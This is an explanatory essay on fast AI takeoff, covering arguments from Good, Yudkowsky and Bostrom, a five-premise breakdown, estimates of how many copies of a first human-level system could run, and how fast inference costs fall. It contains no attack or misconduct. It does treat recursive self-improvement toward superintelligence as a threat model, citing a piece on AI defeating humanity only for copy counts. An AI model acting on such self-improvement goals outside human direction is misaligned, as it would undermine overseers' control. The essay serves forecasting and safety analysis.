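# Fast AI takeoff: how it depends on self-improvement and on the cost of running the first human-level systems

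## What does the fast-takeoff scenario claim, and what does it assume?

An AI takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI can do intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. People who take the fast-takeoff scenario seriously think the transition could take days or months, or at most a very few years. Their main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that some version of this loop already operates, since AI companies report that their own models speed up their research. It is still unclear how strong the loop can get and how soon, and both depend a good deal on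 what it takes to run the systems.

Developers use training compute to create a model, which is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, and inference compute to run the finished model. They can load the same weights onto many machines, so many copies of the model, called instances, can work at the same time. Developers also use experimental compute to test ideas before a full training run. Of the three, only inference compute is used to run automated researchers. Tadepalli's model of AI research includes only inference compute, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of hardware for training or experiments could stall the self-improvement loop.

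As software improves, it takes less computation to reach a given level of capability, which is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The computation needed to train a model to AlexNet's level has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. For the owner of a fixed set of chips, this gain has much the same effect as buying more chips.

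### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

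Good had published a rougher version three years before. In some ways it is closer to the present debate, because it starts with a less capable machine and mentions cost. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of the infant Newton. Its makers educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it to "design a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected the first machine to be expensive because it would have to match the human cortex, which has some ten billion neurons. He also expected machines to link up and act as one, avoiding the slow discussions of human committees. He guessed the date would be 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely.

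The argument depends on how capable the machines are at the start. A machine that outclasses every human designer changes the pace of research by itself, but one that only equals a good researcher adds one researcher to a field that already has thousands. An intelligence explosion starting from human level therefore requires either a great many such machines or machines that improve very quickly, which is why the number of copies and their price matter.

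Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that many people have since questioned this. He treats the issue as one of returns, meaning how much further improvement a system gets when it uses an improvement in its own abilities to improve itself again. He compares this to the multiplication factor k in nuclear physics, which is roughly how many new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the AI equivalent is a "fizzle", in which each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the growth of the world economy slowly enough that people have some chance to react. If k is well above 1 and improvements are reinvested quickly, the result is the explosion.

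Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, but his figures for the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, show that the speed of growth depends on the delay between generations as well as on k. The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its neutrons took two minutes to double only because a small share of them came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. With the same k and no such delay, they would have doubled in a tenth of a second. In AI, the corresponding delay is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one system to the better one it helps to build. A loop with generous returns could still be slow if every round had to wait for a long training run.

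### Effort and resistance

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave several reasons to expect superintelligence soon after AI reaches human level. Human-level systems would help to build better ones. Faster chips would speed them up even if the software stayed the same. Funding would rise steeply once machines matched people. Once one AI had mastered a field, others could copy its program or weights and skip the training. Faster chips alone would be too slow to produce a fast takeoff, because at the rate Bostrom assumed, one doubling every 18 months, the same program would take four and a half years to run eight times as fast. He concluded only that the wait for superintelligence would "not be long", and didn't estimate its length.

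In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he reduced the question to a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. *O* is what Bostrom calls optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. So the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the resistance. None of the three has an agreed unit, and Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative. It is useful for splitting one vague question into two, how effort changes around the time AI reaches human level and how resistance changes.

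Bostrom expected the effort that goes into improving the system to rise in two stages. At first people supply most of it, and it rises because a system that has just reached human level looks very promising and attracts money, researchers and hardware. The second stage starts at what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, every gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into improving it.

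Bostrom acknowledged that resistance was harder to judge, but he saw several ways it could be low near human level. One missing insight might delay programmers for years after everything else was in place, and the system could then jump past human level when they found it. A system that read very fast but knew little might match a person overall, then move far ahead by reading the Library of Congress within weeks. A system's owners could also buy or rent more computers to run more copies. Bostrom calls it a hardware overhang when enough computers for this already exist.

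The reading argument is weaker now because developers train their models on a large part of the public internet long before the models reach human level. A human-level successor will therefore have little of that material left to absorb. The hardware argument is open to a similar doubt, since a developer who gains from more computation has probably bought a lot of it already. How much computation remains for running copies depends on how much the first system needs, which cannot be determined from the fraction.

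Bostrom's equation gives exponential growth even if resistance stays constant, provided the system supplies all the effort. If resistance falls, growth is much faster. In his example, a steady effort by people doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months, which implies that resistance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. At the crossover, the system's own contribution has grown as large as theirs, so total effort has doubled. The next doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. Within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable, and at 18 months the equation gives infinite intelligence.

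Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and the assumption must fail before the curve reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend any such curve into an S shape far earlier, but add that nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. The example also leaves out the case in which improvements keep getting harder to find, which economists' growth equations handle better.

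*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, repeats the durations from Bostrom's book: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades to centuries for a slow one. On that scale, much of what people now call fast takeoff is moderate. In what follows, a takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes decades.

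Writers also differ about when a takeoff ends. In Bostrom's book, it ends with a system vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity, whereas Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. A takeoff takes longer to reach a higher endpoint, so two forecasters can give different durations while expecting the same events.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he allowed that it could be slow if the first human-level machine came out of a large project using expensive supercomputers, at a time when chips had stopped getting cheaper. Its owners could not then cheaply add more hardware. Expanding a system by a factor of thousands might cost a million dollars if it started out on a personal computer, but would cost far more if it started out on a supercomputer.

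### Five premises

That exception makes it plain that self-improvement is only part of what a fast takeoff needs. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Many copies of the first human-level system can run at once.
2. Each copy costs little next to a human worker.
3. The copies work without pause and in concert.
4. Their work makes AI better faster than further improvements get harder.
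5. The hardware and the surrounding world let this happen at once, with no long wait for new chips, power stations or laboratories.

In Bostrom's terms, the number of copies, their cost and how they work determine how much effort is available when the first system arrives. Premise 4 is about how much that effort achieves as resistance to improvement grows. Premise 5 is about delay, and whether the world at the time the system arrives resembles the one forecasters expected.

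Premise 4 can hold even if premises 1 and 2 fail. The premises are easy to confuse because people who picture AI improving itself usually picture thousands of cheap copies doing the research. Suppose instead that the first human-level system fills an entire data center, thinks at the speed of one person and costs $10,000 an hour to run. Suppose also that every doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of the software. If the company that owns the system employs a thousand human researchers, it now has the equivalent of a thousand and one, and its research speeds up by perhaps a tenth of a percent.

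The loop in this example eventually speeds up, as better software makes the system cheaper to run and the company can afford a second copy and then a tenth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and software improvements together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, the money that runs one copy today would run about a thousand in five years, which is longer than an entire fast takeoff. If the loop makes the cost fall faster, the company reaches that number sooner, but humans still do most of the research for most of that time.

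In the reverse case, copies are cheap and plentiful but produce little progress. Tadepalli notes that the standard economic model of research counts researchers as interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and most people who have worked in research would probably agree.

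Copies of a human-level system would be more capable than first-year students, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a reason why running many of them might help less than expected. In its model, many AI agents can do the routine parts of machine-learning work in parallel, but new insight comes from a chain of thoughts in which each depends on the one before. Adding agents does not get through the chain sooner, but faster thinking does. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in under four days.

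The claim that extra copies add nothing to insight is surely too strong. If finding a good idea is partly luck, a thousand copies trying different ideas have a better chance than one copy. But they would still have to pick out the good idea and test it, and a large, cheap, mostly redundant population would satisfy premises 1 and 2 while falling far short of premise 4.

Tadepalli reaches a related result for a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with no growth in hardware or human staff. In the model, this happens only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each unit of computation yields on those tasks both grow fast enough. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computation is spread thinly across them, while efficiency gains alone leave progress limited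 by the work that only humans can do. Tadepalli ran simulations across the plausible range of recent trends, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them.

An argument for one premise therefore gives little support to the others. The following sections assess each premise in turn, starting with how many copies of the first system could run on the hardware used to train it.

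## How many copies could run on the hardware that trained the first system?

A developer training a large model must process trillions of words within a few months, so it uses many chips at once. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the chips are free for other work. One copy of the model needs only a small fraction of them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while running one instance takes a few dozen. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many". Human education has no equivalent, since educating a second physicist costs about as much as educating the first.

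Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. A short calculation can check the number of instances, but working out how many human workers they equal is much harder.

### From training data to copies

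Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model's size is its number of parameters, *N*, which are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so running it takes about 2*N* operations per token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, applies this standard approximation to recent models.

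If training took *T* seconds, the cluster performed 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Suppose it keeps up that pace when it runs the finished model. Then it can process

$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}$$

tokens a second, and if each copy works at *s* tokens a second,

$$\text{copies} = \frac{3D}{T \times s}$$

A cluster that trains a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds processes *D*/*T* tokens a second. Training uses three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the same cluster can run the trained model at 3*D*/*T* tokens a second, whatever the model's size.

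Lukas Finnveden derives the same result in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* and concludes from it that the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies its training cluster can run. This is because developers usually train larger models on more data. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If a model with 100 trillion parameters were trained for a year by that rule, its training cluster could then process 200 million tokens a second, enough to run five million copies at 40 tokens a second each.

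Model size still matters because a larger model takes longer to train on the same data and cluster, so *T* goes up and the number of copies goes down. *N* drops out of the formula only because *T* already reflects it.

### Three sums with real models

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, estimates the number of copies for Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released that year. The post considers a cluster of 24,000 GPUs, each able to produce about 2,000 tokens a second with the finished model, for a total of 48 million tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies.

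The formula gives nearly the same answer. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and the model card reports 6.4 million GPU-hours. Spread over 24,000 GPUs, that is about 11 days, so 3*D*/*T* comes to 47 million tokens a second and the cluster could run 1.17 million copies. The match is a limited test of the formula, because the post's figure of 2,000 tokens a second per GPU implies that the chips run the model about as efficiently as they trained it, which the formula also assumes. At that speed each GPU performs about 280 trillion operations a second, compared with an average of about 270 trillion in Meta's training run.

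The number of copies also depends heavily on the 11-day training time. Meta (2024) built two clusters of this size and used their design to train Llama 3, but a developer could have trained the same model in 100 days on a cluster a ninth as large, which would run only 130,000 copies. Regardless of how long training took, the computation used to train Llama 3 70B could instead run a single copy for about 36,000 years.

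Meta's larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, followed three months later. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,000 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent, so the chips ran at about two fifths of their theoretical top speed. At that rate, training would take about 70 days, which fits within the 39.3 million GPU-hours that Meta reports for the whole Llama 3.1 family. The formula then gives 7.9 million tokens a second, or about 200,000 copies.

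Both are 2024 models well short of human level, and developers have since moved to larger datasets. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to *UberWeb*. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post comparing several estimates of how many copies could run, gives 100 days as a common length for a large training run. Hardware that trained a model on as much data as Qwen3 in 100 days could run about 310,000 copies of it.

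### Efficiency and memory

Chips often work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, in which case the formula overstates the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) assumes a utilization of 5 to 30 percent for running models. At the same numerical precision, that would cut the 200,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B to between 25,000 and 150,000. Developers can recover part of the loss by using less precise numbers, which harm a finished model less than one in training. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the chips' speed, which would raise the range to between 50,000 and 300,000.

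Memory can be a tighter limit. To write a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it is more efficient to serve many copies with each fetch. In the Llama 3 70B example, each GPU serves 50 copies. But each copy also needs its own store of intermediate results for the text it is working on, which takes up about a third of a megabyte per token in this model. Eight of Meta's GPUs have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and the weights fill 140. The rest has room for about 186 copies if each is working on 8,192 tokens, the length of text that Meta used in training. At that length, the whole cluster has room for 560,000 copies, about half the original figure. If each copy is working on 128,000 tokens, the limit in Llama 3.1, eight GPUs have room for only 11 copies and the cluster for 33,000.

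An automated researcher would probably be closer to the second case, since it would have to keep code, papers and earlier results in its context. Still, 33,000 is too low for a future system, because copies don't all fill their contexts at once and newer model designs store much less per token. But Epoch AI notes that when a model writes with a long context, its speed is usually limited by how fast chips can move data in and out of memory. The formula leaves out this limit because it counts only arithmetic.

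### Where the hundreds of millions come from

Some estimates are much larger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the creator of the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each with the computing power used to train it. He compared this to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

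Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that the system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Most of that comes from the size of the training run. Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036 and trained with 10^30 operations, about 26,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If each copy took the same amount of computation to run, Meta's total would be enough to run about 12,000 copies for a year. *Counting AGIs* uses Epoch AI's projections to put the largest possible training run of 2027 at about 3.9 × 10^27 operations, enough for 1.2 million copies. So the sooner human-level AI arrives, the fewer copies its training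 hardware can run, as Finnveden also points out. Karnofsky's number is therefore too high for forecasts of human-level AI within a year or two.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, arrived at about 100 million "human-equivalents" in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He started from hardware and prices:

- By 2027 a leading developer would have tens of millions of GPUs, measured in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and each would cost about a dollar an hour.
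- GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, cost about three cents per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. He expected leading models to stay at roughly that price.
- The fleet could therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
- A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour matches nearly 200 million people.
- Half of the GPUs would be busy with experiments, which leaves about 100 million.

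The two headline figures are within a factor of about three, but this is largely a coincidence, because they count different hardware and define a copy differently. Karnofsky counts only the computation used for training, and he defines a copy as an amount of computation set by comparison with a brain. Aschenbrenner counts all of the developer's hardware, which he expects to be much larger than the training cluster, and he defines a copy by the speed of a person's inner monologue.

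That unit also explains most of the gap between Aschenbrenner's figure and the Llama calculations. A copy that writes 40 tokens a second counts as 24 of his human-equivalents. By his measure, the cluster that trained Llama 3 70B could already run 29 million human-equivalents, although the model clearly can't do the work of 29 million people.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, counted ten tokens a second as the work of one person, six times Aschenbrenner's rate. *Counting AGIs* reports that he assumed GPT-4's training run used 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, which implies hardware able to process about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies.

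### How many tokens make a worker?

All of the token-based estimates so far assume that a token from a model is worth about as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI tested this assumption using GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models (the H100 is the type of GPU that Meta used for Llama 3), and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens. By that comparison, GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people.

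Epoch AI's second comparison used the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to finish a task. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, has timed people on software tasks and run models on the same tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate from 80 million workers to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It notes that this estimate applies only to tasks GPT-5 can do.

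The same correction greatly changes Aschenbrenner's result. The table below assumes the same hardware as his, with half the fleet producing half a trillion tokens an hour, and varies only what counts as an hour of human work.

| What counts as one hour of human work | Tokens | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Inner monologue, Aschenbrenner | 6,000 | 83 million |
| Thinking speed, Epoch AI | 30,000 | 17 million |
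| Ten tokens a second, Davidson | 36,000 | 14 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 100,000 | 5 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The last two rows are better evidence than the others because they rest on finished work, but they are less certain than they look. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* calls the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work a "poorly measured variable". It varies greatly by task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed. But a comment on Finnveden's post reports that a leading system on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix, and that one fix in ten took more than 11.8 million. At Epoch AI's rate, the median is about eleven days of human thought, though the repair is often small. Many of those tokens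 may be text the system read rather than wrote, and it reads much faster than it writes.

Finnveden argued that by the time AI contributes more to AI research than people do, the average token will achieve much less than a second of a researcher's thinking does, and that AI systems will make up the difference by thinking for longer, splitting up tasks and trying many solutions. A later Alignment Forum review of his post objected that models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, can turn extra computation into better thinking as well as more of it. Finnveden replied that a large amount of mediocre thinking can still be as useful as good thinking. This disagreement makes little difference to the size of the population, because either way, producing one worker's output uses the tokens of many copies.

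Even the number of copies in the table's bottom row is far larger than the number of people now doing this work. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. If a human-level system used tokens at about GPT-5's rate and ran on the fleet that Aschenbrenner expected, the first premise of the fast-takeoff argument would hold by a wide margin.

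### Trading training for running

The first human-level system may use many more tokens than that, however, because developers have some choice about where to spend their computation. Epoch AI builds its "train once, deploy many" analysis on this choice. A developer can train a model less and let it think longer, or train it more and let it answer quickly, and reach the same performance. Epoch AI describes the trade with a number *c*. A developer who cuts training compute tenfold has to raise inference compute by a factor of 10^*c* to get the same output. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If twice as many copies also do twice as much work, it follows that

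$$\text{output} \propto C_{\text{run}} \times C_{\text{train}}^{\,c}$$

where *C*_run is inference compute and *C*_train is training compute. With *c* equal to 1, a developer who doubles both gets four times the output, since it has twice as many copies and each makes twice as good use of its computation. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Human economies can get increasing returns from new ideas, but Epoch AI argues that the case is stronger for AI, which benefits from ideas and from copying too.

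Epoch AI names several limits to this argument. The trade usually works over only a few factors of ten. Producing a token also takes some minimum amount of computation, so the gains must stop eventually. And twice as many copies may not do twice as much research, for the reasons given earlier.

The same trade makes a huge initial population less likely. Companies competing to be first have a reason to reach human level as early as they can, with a model that has had less training and makes up for it by thinking longer. *Counting AGIs* points out that human-level AI would then arrive sooner but with fewer copies, and *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* makes a similar concession about reaching human level with groups of weaker models. If *c* is 1, a developer that reaches human level with a tenth of the training compute, on a tenth of the hardware, needs ten times as much computation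 for each worker, so it can run a hundredth as many.

A developer that would otherwise have had 500,000 workers, the lowest figure in the table, would start with 5,000, half the present staff of the leading companies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, the developer would reach 500,000 workers on the same budget in a little over three years.

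## What would an hour of the first system's work cost?

If a developer reaches human level early by having a lightly trained model think for a long time, each task costs more to run than it would with a more fully trained model. How soon the developer could go from a few thousand AI workers to hundreds of thousands depends on what an hour of their work costs and how fast that cost falls.

Economists distinguish fixed cost from marginal cost. The fixed cost of a model is what the developer spends to create it, and it stays the same whether the model then does one task or a billion. The marginal cost is what each further task adds, mostly time on chips and the power to run them. If a model costs *F* to create and *m* to run on each task, then over *n* tasks

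$$\text{average cost per task} = \frac{F}{n} + m$$

Spending $1 billion to create a model adds a dollar to the cost of each task if the model does a billion tasks, but only a cent if it does a hundred billion. The marginal cost doesn't shrink this way because, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out, a developer can spread training costs over more users but has to pay for inference at every use. By the time the first human-level system exists, its owner has already paid the creation cost, *F*, so the number of copies the owner can afford to run depends on the marginal cost, *m*.

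### Why the first system could be expensive

The first system to reach a given level of ability usually costs more to run than later systems at that level. Its developer probably used the largest model it could train and a lot of computation on each task, and nobody has yet had time to build a smaller model that does the same.

Developers can make a system more capable by spending more on computation, and there are several ways to do this. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more their users spend on running them. A developer can also divide a problem among a team of agents, or run the same model on it many times. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $2,000 on average, and someone has to be able to tell it from the failures.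 Such a system can do the task, but few customers would pay that much for it.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this to human-level AI in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He argued that the first human-level models will have less impact if developers keep improving their systems by using more computation at the time of use, and he kept that conclusion in the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. A system that needs a hundred times the computation for each task can do a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. The choice of model already affects how many copies can run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

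Ord added that much depends on whether developers spend the extra inference compute on serving users or on a more complex training program inside the company. In the second case, a model might reason at length about a million problems, and the developer could then train a successor to reach the same answers with less reasoning. This turns a marginal cost into a fixed one, so the successor is cheap to run from its first day. Heavy use of inference compute therefore limits the number of copies only while the system needs it for each new task.

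### What agents cost per hour of human work

Ord later tried to measure the marginal cost. METR's headline figure for a model is its time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked how much of the growth in horizons came from higher spending. Over the seven years in which horizons grew exponentially, he notes, the largest models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. To estimate the cost of having a model do an hour's worth of human work, he divided the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. He compared the result with about $120 an hour for a software engineer.

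Ord used a METR chart of performance against cost to find each model's "sweet spot", the task length at which an hour of work is cheapest. At that length, an hour cost from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost far more per hour. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour where its performance leveled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 failed half the time and cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate.

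Ord concluded that the data give moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. He compared the frontier to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. In his view, a model might be too expensive to be practical when it first reaches a given horizon, and people would then have to wait for the price to fall.

The absolute figures are probably too high. Ord was puzzled by the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from the prices of an older model, o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. The method also tends to overstate costs. A time horizon is an average fitted to tasks of many lengths, and a larger budget raises it partly by letting the model finish tasks much longer than the horizon, so Ord's calculation divides a budget large enough for those long tasks by a shorter time.

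More recent prices allow a rough check. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If Astra, like GPT-5, needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, and OpenAI billed them all at the output rate, the hour would cost $4 to $40. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $10 per million, it would cost $1 to $10. These costs are well below an engineer's pay, so today's agents look affordable on tasks they can already do. The first human-level system might still be expensive, because it would also have to do the tasks that today's agents can't.

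### How fast the price falls

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

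Other estimates of how fast costs fall vary a good deal. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about the same range. The second paper also cites earlier work in which the average cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Several changes are lowering the price. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation) and find ways to use less computation per token. Models also learn to reason more concisely. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to get about 27 percent of the problems right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a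 year. Hardware also lowers the price. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as its raw computing capacity.

Better reliability can cut the price of a success even if the price per attempt stays the same. In the example above, the system succeeded once in a hundred attempts at $20 each, so a success cost $2,000. If the next model succeeds half the time, a success costs $40.

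A cheaper equivalent can soon follow an expensive model, as OpenAI's releases show. At the end of September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of tests and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). Seven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost.

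Suppose an AI system first completes a task for $10,000, and the same task would take an engineer a week. At $120 an hour, the engineer costs $4,800, so the system starts at about twice the human price. If the system's price falls 13-fold a year, the task costs about $770 after one year and $59 after two, or about a sixth and then 1 percent of the engineer's price.

The decline slows over time, however. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the quarterly rate slowed steadily from the first figure to the second, the $10,000 task would cost about $270 after one year and $29 after two. The price of an expensive first system would therefore fall sooner than the average rate implies.

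But part of the early fall in price may be a fall in profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. A developer running copies for its own research doesn't pay itself that premium, so its costs start lower than the market price and fall more slowly. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr points out that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so some of the price decline may also reflect growing subsidies. For a developer's own costs, the later rate of 4.7-fold may be the safer guide, and it is close to the fourfold annual fall in computing costs that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

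### How long would an expensive first system delay abundance?

If an hour of the system's work first costs *C*₀ and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, it reaches a target *C* after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C)}{\ln f} \text{ years}$$

The table applies this to two targets, $120 and $1.20 an hour. At $120, the system costs as much as Ord's engineer, and at $1.20, its owner could run a hundred copies for the price of one engineer.

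| First cost per hour of human work | Years to $120, at 13-fold | Years to $120, at 4.7-fold | Years to $1.20, at 13-fold | Years to $1.20, at 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| $10,000 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| $100,000 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 |

Even a very high first cost delays abundance by only a few years, because each tenfold increase in that cost adds about eleven months at the faster rate and a year and a half at the slower one. But a fast takeoff lasts days to months, and at these rates the cost of a system that starts at $10,000 an hour takes well over a year to fall to the level of a human salary. Such a system could set off a fast takeoff at once only if its own research cut the cost much faster than people have.

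An expensive system could still matter before then if its owner saved it for the most valuable work. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings. An idea that made this hardware 1 percent more productive would be worth about $400 million a year, enough to pay for 40,000 hours of the system's work at $10,000 an hour. But a company that can hire a person to have the same idea for $120 an hour has no reason to pay $10,000, unless such people are too few or too slow. There are probably not many tasks for which people are too few or too slow but a system at exactly human level would be useful.

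All of this assumes that the price trend continues for human-level systems, which it may not. Epoch AI expects that models below some minimum size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers distill them. It also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, a cheap model can match an expensive one on a benchmark without being able to do the same work.

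The GPT-6.2 results show signs of this. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the general index, but on a separate index of coding agents it scored three points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis traced the drop mainly to one test, in which the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. That fault would matter a great deal in an automated researcher whose reports other copies rely on.

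Benchmarks also leave out part of the cost of real work. Another reader, commenting as Mira on Roodman and Bye's article, wrote that open-ended work needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the price of these to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. There is no long price series for such work, because models only recently became able to do much of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, and the price of meeting that standard can't start to fall until some system does.

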